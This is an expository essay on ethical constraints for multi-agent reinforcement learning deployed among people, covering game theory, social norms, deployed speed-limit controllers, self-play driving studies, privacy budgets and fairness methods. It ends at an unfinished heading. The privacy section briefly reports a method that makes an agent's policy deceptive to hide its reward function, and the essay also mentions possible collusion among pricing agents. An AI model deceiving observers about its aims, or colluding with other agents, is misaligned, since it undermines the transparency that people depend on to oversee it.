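# Ethical and Social Constraints on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Deployed Among People

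## Learning agents among other agents and people

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn at the same time in a shared environment, each from its own rewards. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a program that sets a speed limit, a simulated car or a delivery robot. When such agents are deployed, their choices affect people who took no part in the training. Those people live with norms, laws and moral claims that an agent's reward may not account for. Which of these bind the agents and their builders, and how engineers could incorporate them into what the agents learn, depend first on how the learning works and where the agents are in use.

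### From one learner to many

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions it shifts towards the actions that have brought more reward in total. Its rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. Zhou, Liu and Tang (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, give the standard model for a single learner, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each change of state, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent searches for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the second, and so on. Q-learning, a popular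 method, keeps an estimate of this total for every action in every state. After each step it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action available next.

Designers choose the states, the available actions and the reward. If they leave a consideration out of all three, it can affect the policy only by accident.

With several agents, the model becomes a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. Each agent has its own actions and reward function, but all share the same state. The next state and every agent's reward depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' actions at that step. How good one agent's policy is therefore depends on the others' policies. A set of policies is an equilibrium if no agent can raise its own expected total reward by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. A policy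 is dominant if it is best for the agent whatever the others do. Most games have no dominant policies, but where every agent has one, those policies together form an equilibrium. An equilibrium can still be bad for the agents or for anyone else, since it only rules out gains from one agent changing its policy alone. A game can also have several equilibria, such as everybody driving on the left and everybody driving on the right.

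The Markov assumption is that the present state and action are enough to predict what comes next. Zhou and colleagues point out that this fails for any single learner in a group. The same action in the same state brings different results over time, because the other agents revise their policies. A common remedy is to give the training algorithm every agent's information, then restrict each agent to its own observations after training.

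In self-play, every agent in the simulation runs a copy of the same developing policy, so the other players improve as the agent does, and the task grows harder without anyone designing a curriculum. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) note another advantage in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, which is that the changing mixture of behaviour produces dangerous encounters that hardly ever occur in recordings of human drivers. The drawback is that the policy adapts to copies of itself rather than to people.

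### The pavement example

To illustrate these definitions, suppose two learning delivery robots meet a pedestrian on a pavement too narrow for all three. Each robot can yield, by stopping until the way is clear, or push past. The rewards measure only delay. If both robots yield, each waits for the pedestrian and loses 2. If one yields and the other pushes past, the one that yields waits for everyone and loses 5, while the other loses nothing. If both push past, they slow each other slightly and each loses 1.

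| | Robot B yields | Robot B pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot A yields** | A −2, B −2 | A −5, B 0 |
| **Robot A pushes** | A 0, B −5 | A −1, B −1 |

Pushing is the dominant strategy for robot A. Pushing rather than yielding gets it 0 instead of −2 if B yields, and −1 instead of −5 if B pushes. The same holds for B, so the only equilibrium is for both robots to push.

Learning quickly leads both agents to push. If B yields with probability p, A can expect −5 + 3p from yielding and −1 + p from pushing, so pushing is better by 4 − 2p, which is never less than 2. Early in training, when B still yields often, A's estimate for yielding is closer to −2. As B learns to push, the target for that estimate falls and the estimate sinks towards −5, which makes yielding look steadily worse.

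This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's dominant choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. But here the robots do better at the equilibrium, where both push and each loses 1, than they would if both yielded and each lost 2. Better cooperation between the robots would therefore not help the pedestrian. Even if the designers gave each robot the sum of both rewards, the robots would still push, since that sum is −2 when both push, −4 when both yield and −5 when they differ.

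Repeated meetings would not change this either. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can sustain cooperation by threatening to withdraw it. Here each robot can limit its loss to 1 per meeting by always pushing, and any arrangement that includes some yielding leaves at least one robot losing more than that on average.

No reward includes the pedestrian's interest, and the model treats the pedestrian as part of the environment, not as an agent. One could include the pedestrian's loss in the sum. If the pedestrian loses nothing when both robots yield, mutual yielding becomes the best outcome overall once the pedestrian loses more than 2 when both robots push. But somebody would have to choose the size of that loss, and it is far from obvious that a person's claim to walk down the street undisturbed should be added up against a robot's delay.

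### What is in use among people

Agents that learned together have already interacted before release, so their builders can study the behaviour they settled into. Agents that learned separately may interact for the first time in public. Some systems that appear to contain many learners have a single central one.

The clearest case of joint training in public use is speed-limit control on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. On 8 March 2024, 67 learned controllers went live on a 17-mile stretch that carries about 160,000 vehicles a day. In *Real-World Deployment and Assessment…*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) model the problem as a Markov game in which every controller is an agent. Every 30 seconds, each controller chooses a limit between 30 and 70 miles per hour, based on nearby traffic and the limit chosen by the next controller down the road. The reward penalises high limits in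 congestion and favours gradual slowing before a queue and high limits when the road is clear. Eight controllers learned together in a traffic simulator, sharing one set of policy parameters, and the team then ran the policy on all 67. The policy made about 34 million decisions in its first six months, and the team reported in March 2025 that it was still running.

Even here, the engineers did not rely on the reward alone to enforce traffic rules. In a slowdown, a national manual allows the speed limit to fall by at most 10 miles per hour from one sign to the next. The reward encouraged the policy to follow this rule but did not guarantee it, so the engineers removed the forbidden options before the policy chose, and added overrides for other requirements. The widely quoted figure is that up to 98% of the policy's decisions took effect without being overridden, but this excludes signs with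 unusually low maximum limits. With those included, the figures are 81% westbound and 87% eastbound. The evidence on safety is weaker. Crashes at times when the signs were showing reduced limits, or would have been, fell from 18.4 to 15.8 a month. But Zhang and colleagues pooled a year of data, and an older rule-based system ran the signs for most of that year, so although the fall may well be real, it cannot be credited to the learned controllers.

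Interstate 24 seems to be unusual. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (February 2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues judged that groups of advanced AI agents in operation were still relatively rare and often tightly controlled. Their example from logistics is the automated warehouse. Unlike a pavement, a warehouse has an operator who decides on the layout, the machines and who may enter. The example shows only that many machines work side by side, which they can do without having learned together.

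Joint training for driving is thriving, but only in simulators. *SHRED* (2026) trains vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians together, each type with its own rewards. Here the pedestrians learn too, but they are simulated and serve to improve traffic simulation. Rowe and colleagues train camera-based driving policies by self-play and test them in a simulator and on recorded road data. Such policies are hard to move onto real machines. *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (2026) reports that agents that do well in simulation often struggle with the sensor noise and delays of physical hardware, and that most studies never attempt the transfer. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) also describes the real-world use of simulator-trained driving policies as limited. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues,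 2024) mentions a 2022 test of learned controllers in 100 cars, but field trials like this one fall short of regular service.

The simulated results are still relevant to real streets because they show what agents learn about people when the reward does not account for them. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) treats driving as a game of mixed motives, in which drivers have private destinations but need shared conventions. When agents are rewarded only for reaching their goals safely, self-play can produce conventions that work among copies of the same policy but fail with humans. In the paper's tests, such a policy had a collision rate of 1.0% among copies of itself and 2.7% among replayed human drivers. Part of that gap is an artefact of the test, since a replayed driver cannot brake and sometimes hits the learned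 driver's car from behind. The rate among replayed humans was still 2.1% when only collisions caused by the learned driver were counted.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used self-play to train driving agents on a street map of Tartu, Estonia, with the aim of eventually driving on the real streets. Their reward covers progress, collisions between vehicles, road edges, red lights and comfort, but has no term for yielding to pedestrians. They then built 64 test scenes at crosswalks. When a pedestrian stood waiting, the car stopped in 39% of scenes. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14%, drove over the crosswalk behind the pedestrian in 71%, and cut across in front in 15%. The paper reports a yielding rate of 85% because it counts passing behind as yielding, though a pedestrian might not.

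This is less bleak than the invented pavement, where the robots always push. One likely reason is that the cars' observations do not distinguish pedestrians from vehicles, so caution learned around cars partly carries over to people on foot. Caution around pedestrians would then be a by-product, which would fit its patchiness. Similarly, the cars had a working method for deciding which went first at junctions, but it was not the traffic code. In 63 scenes where two cars were on course to collide at a junction, none did, yet the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road in 59% of them. Hiding the stop lines from the cars changed the outcome in only one scene.

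On public roads, however, a company usually trains one driver and releases many copies of it. The largest example at hand is the robotaxi company Waymo, whose cars had covered more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company's driving system learns by reinforcement in simulation, and that an improved version goes onto the road only after it passes the company's safety process. The simulated traffic reacts to the learning car, somewhat as agents in a Markov game react to each other. But reactive traffic need not consist of other learners pursuing their own rewards, and Waymo describes training a single driver.

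Teams of language-model agents, programs that act on a user's behalf through text and software tools, mostly belong here too. Hammond and colleagues found that groups of advanced agents were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to military commanders, while developers still built and tested AI systems in isolation. Researchers do train language models jointly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes R-Zero, in which one model learns to pose problems at the edge of what a second can solve while the second learns to solve them, and Agent0, which extends the idea to tasks with tools. Both are ways to produce more capable models, and neither is evidence that the teams now working among people learned as teams. Pricing agents run by rival sellers in the same market raise the problem of collusion, which needs separate treatment.

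Lyft's system for matching riders with drivers is a single learner dealing with many people, though it can look like a multi-agent learner. It handles hundreds of millions of matches a year and has kept learning while in service since 2021. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, explain that it needs to keep learning because each match moves a driver across town and so changes which matches are possible next. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, is also one policy learning from many people. It answers over 400 million requests a day and gathers fresh data for its next update every two hours or less.

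These two are also exceptions because most reinforcement learners, as Behdin and colleagues observe, stop learning on release. Their builders fix the policy and retrain it when performance slips. A robot released with a fixed policy would no longer drift towards pushing, but it would keep treating pedestrians as it did at the end of training, however they came to feel about it, until someone retrained it.

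## What a social norm is, and how it differs from a law, a moral requirement and a safety limit

A pedestrian who complains that a delivery robot pushed past might mean that it was rude, broke the law, wronged somebody, or came dangerously close. Any of these can be true without the others, and an engineer would have to fix each one differently.

### Two definitions of a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives an exact definition in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). It applies to situations of mixed motives, in which people's interests partly conflict but everyone could gain from cooperating. A rule is a social norm in a group, for situations of that kind, if enough members of the group meet two conditions:

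- They know that the rule exists and applies to such situations.
- They prefer to follow it, provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it too.

Bicchieri distinguishes empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what others do, from normative expectations, which are beliefs about what others think one ought to do. Some people comply with a norm because they find others' expectations reasonable, while others comply only if they think someone might punish or reward them.

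Suppose that in some town anyone pushing a trolley along a narrow pavement pulls in to let walkers by. Most people push a trolley on some days and walk on others, so they all gain from the practice, even though stopping delays whoever has the trolley. The practice is a social norm if enough people follow it only as long as they think others follow it and expect them to do the same. Someone who would pull in regardless has another motive, such as kindness.

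A norm can exist without anybody following it. Bicchieri cites Colin Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers, who reportedly mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help that would have to be repaid. An observer would have seen few favours returned, yet the secrecy makes sense only if the Ik recognised a norm of returning them.

The pavement example shows how a preference can become conditional. Suppose passers-by complain whenever a robot pushes past, and each complaint lowers that robot's reward by an amount f. If f is below 2, pushing is still dominant. If f is above 4, yielding is dominant. Between 2 and 4, each robot does best by doing what the other does, so both yielding and both pushing are equilibria. A robot should then yield only if it expects the other to yield with a probability above (4 − f)/2, which is one half when f is 3. The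 robots alone have nothing to gain from yielding, so this is not a full case of mixed motives. But in Bicchieri's account, expectations have a similar effect on people, turning a game in which everyone is tempted to defect into one in which norm followers want to cooperate if the others do. Once f passes 4, the robot yields whatever it expects the other to do, so in her sense it is no longer following a norm.

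Researchers who build learning agents often prefer a definition based on what the agents can observe. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) calls a behaviour normative when a widespread, conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. A sanction is any act that conveys approval or disapproval. It need not reach its target, since people also learn a norm by hearing gossip about someone who broke it. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions…* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) builds this idea into a Markov game in which everyone knows which actions are sanctions and can see them happen. In its everyday example, when one driver could honk at another, honking counts as disapproval and silence counts as approval. This is convenient for an algorithm but overcounts approval, since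 a driver may stay silent merely because they are tired or timid.

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction…* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) defines a norm more simply, as a function that takes an agent's history of states and actions and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for violation. Its agents infer norms from what others do, especially when others act against their own interests, and need no sanctions. But a safety limit can have exactly the same form, so one cannot tell from the function alone why anyone should comply.

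Bicchieri's definition usually covers the same rules as the sanction theorists' definitions, but hers also allows for norms that people follow even though nobody would punish a breach. This matters for a learner because a rule that everybody follows produces hardly any sanctions to learn from. For example, if few people stare at strangers, a learner will rarely see anyone scolded for it.

### Conventions, laws, moral requirements, preferences and safety limits

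A convention needs less support than a social norm, because self-interest is enough to sustain it. Bicchieri defines a convention as a solution to a coordination problem, where people mainly want to match what others do, as in speaking a shared language. If everyone else switched, each person would want to switch too. A convention exists only as long as people follow it.

A law is an explicit rule that a state has formally established. Bicchieri (2014) explains in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* that a law specifies whom it covers, when it applies and what the penalties are, whereas social norms are often unspoken and have no datable origin. *A theory of appropriateness* treats laws as the subclass of norms that people can put into words. Keeping the two separate is more useful here because a law can stay in force when nobody expects anyone to obey it.

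According to Bicchieri, a moral norm differs from a social norm in that people's commitment to it does not depend on what others do. People accept "nobody else pays" as a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, but they don't excuse a soldier who murders prisoners because the rest of the unit did the same. This distinction is about people's attitudes, which can be mistaken. Someone can be unconditionally committed to a bad rule, and a whole group can overlook something it owes to outsiders. A moral requirement holds whether or not the group recognises it, so surveys of what people condemn are evidence about moral requirements but cannot settle what they are.

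*A theory of appropriateness* casts doubt on any such separation. Following the philosopher Michael Walzer, it holds that people feel breaches of their own culture's local rules as strongly as breaches of supposedly universal ones. That may well be true, but it does not follow that the breaches matter equally.

A preference is what one person wants. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect one another to, but, as Bicchieri points out, each would wear a coat whatever the others did. A passenger who wants the robotaxi to hurry has a preference, and it doesn't bind anyone else on the road.

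A safety limit is a bound on behaviour that designers set to keep the chance or severity of harm low, such as a minimum distance from pedestrians. That distance is based on facts about braking and injury, so it remains justified even if every other driver ignores it. Engineers can often check a safety limit from positions and speeds at a single moment, whereas checking compliance with a norm may require knowing who arrived first or who gave way last time.

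### Four hard cases

Driving on the left is a convention, and Bicchieri uses the choice of side as an example of one. But a driver on the wrong side endangers other people, so they want everyone to comply and blame those who do not. Bicchieri expects conventions of this sort to become full social norms. In Britain, driving on the left is also the law, and drivers have a moral requirement not to endanger others. When Sweden switched from left to right in 1967, the convention and the law changed overnight, while the moral requirement stayed the same, though meeting it now meant driving on the right.

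Suppose that people on a narrow street give way to anyone who makes eye contact and nods. The custom is friendly and mutual, and people who ignore it get cold looks, so it is a social norm on both definitions. Blind pedestrians cannot take part, so they wait longest, and a robot that learned the custom perfectly would leave them waiting too. Historical norms have also excluded people. According to Bicchieri, who draws on the sociologist Norbert Elias, European aristocrats came to use table manners to keep out people from other classes. Widespread compliance also does not show that people approve of a norm. Each person may privately dislike it, see everyone else following it, and conclude that the others believe in it. A robot that inferred approval from behaviour would make the same mistake.

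A car can be rude, for example by refusing to let anyone merge, while keeping its safety limits and perhaps breaking no law. The Tartu study gives a more serious example, in which the learned cars usually drove behind a pedestrian who was already on the crosswalk. That need not cause a collision, but someone who expected the car to stop has a complaint, and in many places a legal one. Bicchieri observes that people tend to read a breach of their personal space as hostile or threatening. A rude car can therefore frighten people without hitting anyone.

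The two definitions of a norm give different answers about a law that everyone breaks. On a road where all the traffic exceeds the speed limit and drivers honk at anyone who does not, the norm under the sanction account is to speed. Under Bicchieri's account, there may also be a dormant norm of keeping to the limit, if enough drivers would do so once they expected others to. Recordings of traffic cannot reveal this, because they show only what drivers do under their present expectations. Researchers would have to ask the drivers, or change their expectations and observe what they do. The speed limit still applies under either definition, and a robotaxi company cannot normally defend itself on the grounds that everyone else was speeding.

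### The vocabulary of obligations

Engineers need to state these rules precisely to encode them. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler use terms from deontic logic, the logic of duties, in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*. They write O(α | β) for "α is obligatory when β holds".

| Term | Meaning | Traffic example |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation, O(α) | α must hold | Keep to the left. |
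| Prohibition, F(α) | α must not hold, which is the same as O(not α) | Do not drive on the pavement. |
| Conditional norm, O(α \| β) | α must hold when β does | Stop when the light is red. |
| Permission as exception | Lifts an obligation in a special case | You may pass the red light if a police officer waves you through. |
| Maintenance obligation | Once triggered, α must hold until a deadline | From the school sign to the end of the zone, stay below 20 miles per hour. |
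| Achievement obligation | Once triggered, α must come about before a deadline | After the lane-closure sign, change lanes before you reach the barrier. |
| Contrary-to-duty obligation | Arises only when someone breaks another obligation | Do not hit parked cars. If you hit one, stop and leave your details. |

A deadline can be an event or a place as well as a time. Contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once another obligation has been violated, have caused logicians the most trouble. Obligations that describe only what happens when everyone behaves properly give no guidance once somebody has misbehaved. Neufeld and colleagues attribute the failure of early, simple deontic logics to this inability to handle violations. For example, a car trained only to avoid collisions has not learned what to do after one. One remedy is to describe each violation in logic and attach a penalty to it.

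### Following norms instead of inferring values

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) opposes a more ambitious alternative to norms, in which designers try to find out what people value and build machines that promote it. It argues that people's values conflict, that no agreed scale ranks every outcome, and that inferring everyone's preferences and planning how best to satisfy them is computationally intractable. It adds that no developer with a realistic chance of building an impartially benevolent machine has an incentive to do so.

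Self-driving cars can follow the rules of the road without anyone settling what makes a life go well, and people with very different aims can negotiate those rules in public. A norm also leaves room for choice. An agent forbidden to push past pedestrians can still take many routes at many speeds, whereas an agent told to maximise a quantity has to pick whatever scores highest.

*A theory of appropriateness* supports the same conclusion by claiming that societies contain disagreements that no amount of argument would resolve, and that they hold together through shared rules, courts and legislatures. A hidden common goal of humanity therefore need not exist, even if we search for one. In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield similarly proposes aligning AI with the changing normative systems of human societies instead of extracting people's preferences and embedding them.

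The premise about disagreement is strong, but the claim that norms are easier to learn than values has less support. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, whose agents needed orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn norms from sanctions. That experiment compared two ways of learning norms and did not test learning values, so it does not establish the claim. The faster learners also had a reasonably accurate model of their environment and a set of candidate rules to choose from, and they could see everything the other agents did. It is still plausible that a short list of yes-or-no rules is easier to learn than everything people care about.

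The obvious objection is that norms can be unjust, as with the custom of nodding. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that many norms are oppressive. They propose aligning machines with norms that people have negotiated or would agree to on fair terms, and ideally with ones that nobody could reasonably reject. This meets the objection, but someone has to work out what all the affected people could accept, which requires knowing a good deal about their interests and reasons. Avoiding that work was part of the appeal of norms. The task is still smaller than ranking every possible outcome, because it concerns the rules for one role at a time.

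Existing norms may also not cover a new situation, so people extend them from familiar situations that resemble it. A delivery robot is a bit like a pedestrian, a vehicle and a piece of luggage, and each likeness suggests a different rule about who gives way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would ask what the parties would have agreed to if they had discussed it. *A theory of appropriateness* puts more trust in language models, whose answers already reflect that a cleaner may throw away a stray sweet wrapper but not a stray phone. This helps systems that use language but does little for driving policies like those in Tartu.

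Finally, norms can conflict, as when an ambulance comes up behind a car waiting at a red light. Neufeld and colleagues explain why resolving such conflicts with an absolute ranking of norms can fail. If every action carries some risk of breaking the highest norm, the agent will sacrifice all the lower norms, and its task, to reduce that risk even slightly. For example, a car that gave absolute priority to avoiding collisions would stay parked. They therefore let a large improvement on a lower norm outweigh a marginal loss on a higher one. This is sensible, but someone then has to decide how much of one norm is worth how much of another, which is the kind of question that following norms was supposed to avoid.

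### Whether human norms bind machines

Under Bicchieri's definition, a robot with a fixed policy and no beliefs about others cannot follow a social norm, although its behavior can match what the norm requires. The norm may still apply to the people responsible for the robot. Bicchieri remarks that it is irrational to resent a computer for malfunctioning, but reasonable to resent a seller who should have known about the fault. Similarly, a pedestrian can reasonably resent a robot's operator.

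The sanction account makes it easier to count machines as participants. Vinitsky and colleagues imagine human drivers honking at self-driving cars, and the cars using a shared record of the honks to adapt to the driving customs of different cities. This works only if the cars keep learning or somebody retrains them.

Even if social norms do apply to machines, they may differ from the norms for people. What is appropriate depends on the role. *A theory of appropriateness* gives the example that a comedy-writing assistant and a teaching assistant should not talk alike, and "delivery robot" is a new role. Two people take turns on a narrow pavement partly because both have somewhere to be. A robot's delay inconveniences its operator and perhaps a customer, so pedestrians might reasonably expect the robot to give way every time.

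Some experimental evidence suggests that people hold robots to different standards than humans. In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) asked people about a runaway train that either a repairman or a repair robot could divert, killing one miner to save several. Participants expected the robot, more than the man, to divert the train, and blamed it more if it did not. A life-and-death scenario is a poor guide to everyday norms, such as how to behave on a pavement, but the result gives designers a reason to ask people what they expect of robots instead of assuming that human norms carry over.

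Safety limits, laws and moral requirements carry over to machines more easily than social norms do. A car on the wrong side of the road is dangerous whether a person or a machine is steering it. Legislators can make operators answerable for what their machines do, and a company owes pedestrians no less when it sends a robot instead of a courier.

Machines may also weaken norms they do not hold. People keep to a norm only while they expect enough others to do so. Bicchieri notes that in repeated experiments with games like the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation starts high and drops steeply once some players defect. A fleet of robots that always pushes past could lead people with trolleys to stop pulling in as well, if they count the robots among the others whose behaviour matters to the norm, though the norm might survive if they see the robots only as obstacles.

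## What is owed to people affected by many learning systems at once

Lists of ethical requirements for AI usually include privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability. Zhou and colleagues discuss the first three as ethical constraints on multi-agent learning, and Hammond and colleagues add accountability. People have some claim to all four regardless of local custom, and the law protects part of each. But the usual definitions are written for a single system. Someone looking for a flat may deal in one week with a letting agency's screening program, a bank's credit model and an insurer's pricing agent. Each system can meet its own standard while together they treat the person in a way that none of those standards would permit.

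### Privacy losses add up

The most widely used exact definition of privacy is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and other computer scientists introduced in 2006. Take any two sets of data, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

The number ε is the privacy budget. At 0, the output reveals nothing about the person's record, and larger budgets allow it to reveal more. Engineers usually meet the condition by adding random noise, for instance to a published count or to the updates that train a policy.

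Suppose ten systems hold data on the same person, each with a privacy budget of ε = 0.5 and its own independent noise. The probabilities multiply, so the exponents add, and the joint guarantee weakens to ε = 5. The budget limits how much the outputs can shift an observer's odds on a guess about the person, by a factor of e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 for one system and e^5 ≈ 148 for all ten. An observer who initially sees a 1% chance that the person has a certain illness could reach at most 1.6% from one system's output, but as much as 60% from all ten. These are worst cases, and the real loss is often smaller. Sharper theorems give lower totals by accepting a tiny chance that the guarantee fails, but they help mainly with large numbers of small losses. They would cut the total for a thousand systems at 0.01 each from 10 to about 1.6, but would barely change it for ten systems at 0.5.

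The mathematics is sound, but, as Hammond and colleagues point out, often nobody controls how many systems deal with the same people. To keep the total at 1, each of the ten would need a budget of 0.1, which for a simple count means five times as much noise, and even then an eleventh system would break the limit. Each agent can keep to its own budget, but the limit on the group's total can be enforced only by deployers who pool their records or a regulator who keeps a record for them. Unfortunately, a record of which systems hold data on whom is itself sensitive.

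Some technical work on privacy protects something other than the people affected by the agents. Zhou and colleagues describe schemes that encrypt what agents exchange, but encryption does not limit what their behaviour reveals. A delivery robot that has learned when a household is out may reveal this through the timing of its deliveries. They also describe ways to hide an agent's reward function from observers, which protects the agent's owner. One of these methods makes the agent's policy deceptive, which is hard to reconcile with transparency.

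### Fairness among agents

In multi-agent learning, "fairness" usually means fairness among the agents. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies* (Grupen, Selman and Lee, 2021), for example, reports that maximising only a team's reward produces unfair outcomes for individual members.

Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, train agents for fairness and efficiency together, with a method called FEN. Let uᵢ be agent i's average reward so far, and ū the average of this figure over all the agents. Agent i then learns from the reward

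(ū / c) / (d + |uᵢ/ū − 1|),

where c is the largest reward available in one step and d is a small constant, 0.1 in the experiments, that prevents division by zero. The top of the fraction grows when the group makes good use of its resources. The bottom grows when the agent is either ahead of the average or behind it. If four agents fully share a resource worth 1 per step, ū is 0.25, and an agent exactly at the average receives 2.5. An agent with twice the average receives about 0.23, and so does one with nothing.

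A single policy has trouble learning both aims, so each FEN agent has a controller that picks one of four sub-policies every 25 or 50 steps. One sub-policy is trained on the ordinary reward. The other three are rewarded for behaving in distinguishable ways, which gives the controller several ways to make room for other agents. After training, the controller tends to choose the self-interested sub-policy when its agent is behind and one of the other three when its agent is ahead.

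| Task | Self-interested agents | FEN agents |
|---|---|---|
| Four agents share one resource | 96% use; worst-off agent 0, best-off 0.88 | 90% use; worst-off 0.18, best-off 0.28 |
| Ten agents collect items and grow faster with each one | 791 items; from 1 to 202 per agent | 830 items; from 79 to 94 per agent |
| Five agents make parts for a joint product | 19 products | 48 products |

Fairness slightly reduced efficiency in the first task and raised output in the other two. The gain in the third makes sense because every product needs a part from every agent. Jiang and Lu also prove that if each agent found the best policy for this reward, the group would use all its resources and share them equally. The proof does not show that training will find these policies, and the reward's design assumes that no single agent changes the average much, which is doubtful with only four agents.

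In *DECAF* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025), each agent estimates the value of its options and a central program decides the allocation. The program maximises (1 − β) × utility + β × fairness, where β is a weight between 0 and 1. In the main experiments, fairness is the negative of the variance in what agents receive. One version learns utility and fairness separately, so an operator can change β without retraining. In Kumar and Yeoh's adaptation of the shared-resource task, the worst-off agent did well under this version and got nothing under FEN, although FEN had achieved the opposite in its own setting. They had to alter FEN to work with a central allocator, so the comparison is a weak test of FEN, but it suggests that a fairness result in one set-up may not hold in another.

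The latest successor, *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026), has stronger guarantees. It weights a gain to each agent by 1/Vᵢ^α, where Vᵢ is the agent's expected total reward plus a constant. At α = 0, all gains count equally. At α = 1, a gain to an agent with Vᵢ = 2 counts five times as much as the same gain to an agent with Vᵢ = 10, and as α grows, only the worst-off agent matters. The agents update one at a time, each accounting for the changes just made. In the exact algorithm, no update lowers the group's objective, and the policies approach equilibria, which can still be poor. The versions that run on neural networks only approximate it.

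Xu and colleagues tested these versions on two simulated dilemmas. In one, where apples regrow only if agents leave enough of them, the new methods gathered slightly more than methods that maximise the total, and shared the apples more evenly. In the other, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, the gain in apples was minimal, and an earlier fairness method without the guarantees seemed to do better. Training also became unstable when α was above 1, because it then depended on the slowest learners. The method also needs positive rewards, but a robot's delays count as negative ones. Adding a constant would make them positive, but it would also change how much extra weight the worst-off agent gets.

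All these methods trade fairness against other goals. *AdaFair-MARL* (2025) instead treats an even workload as a constraint, with a penalty that adjusts during training. Either way, fairness among agents is a requirement on the group, because no agent can satisfy it alone.

### Fairness to people

In the invented pavement example, both robots push past and each loses 1. The robots' losses are equal, but these figures don't include any effect on the pedestrian. Fairness among agents is fairness to people only when each agent represents a person, as when a platform divides work among drivers.

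*Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2020) defines fairness over users, who may be individuals or groups, and gives each user a separate entry in the reward. It scores the users' outcomes with a function that must meet three conditions. Swapping two users' outcomes must not change the score. Moving some reward from a better-off user to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, must raise the score. Any change that benefits somebody and harms nobody must also raise it. One such function sorts the users from worst-off to best-off, multiplies their outcomes by decreasing weights, such as 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and adds the results. With two users, outcomes of 4 and 5 score 3.25, while outcomes of 1 and 9 score only 2.75 although their sum is higher.

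Zimmer and colleagues tested their method on a simulated grid of nine junctions, each with a learning traffic light. It brought waiting times below those of an optimised fixed schedule, while FEN failed to settle on a policy. But the "users" in this test were the junctions, and each depended on one agent. If the average wait is 40 seconds at every junction, a commuter who crosses three waits two minutes on average, while a neighbour who crosses one waits 40 seconds. Zimmer and colleagues left users who depend on several agents for future work. Kumar and Yeoh, and Xu and colleagues, went back to measuring fairness over agents.

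Hammond and colleagues say that researchers understand little about how fairness guarantees combine, in contrast to privacy guarantees. This leaves a gap where several systems affect the same person, because each system's own record is not enough. For example, if three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of sound applicants, and 10,000 such applicants try all three, there will be 3,000 wrongful refusals whether they fall on the same people or different ones.

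| How the errors overlap | Applicants refused at least once | Applicants refused by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2,710 | 10 |
| Half of each lender's errors come from a shared fault | 1,922 | 501 |
| Identical | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants and their errors are independent, 0.1% of applicants are wrongly refused by all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If their errors are identical, 10% are. Sharing only half the errors makes refusal by all three about fifty times as common as it is with independent errors. Shared errors are realistic because developers often build on the same models, data and tools. The systems can also come to share errors after release, if one lender's system learns to treat another's refusal as a bad sign.

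Each lender arguably owes applicants more than an accurate decision, because being shut out of credit altogether is a far worse harm than having to apply twice, and each lender can foresee that harm when it chooses the same supplier as everybody else. Hammond and colleagues note that systems which decide cooperatively might cancel out one another's unfairness. For example, a lender could take a second look at anyone the other two had refused. That would require lenders to share data about applicants, which would reduce applicants' privacy, and cooperation between rivals could lead to collusion.

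A cap on the error rate applies to each agent separately, and all three rows of the table would meet it. Limiting the number of people turned away by every system would constrain the agents as a group. It is up to the deployers to meet that limit, for example by using different suppliers and offering human review.

### Explaining a joint decision

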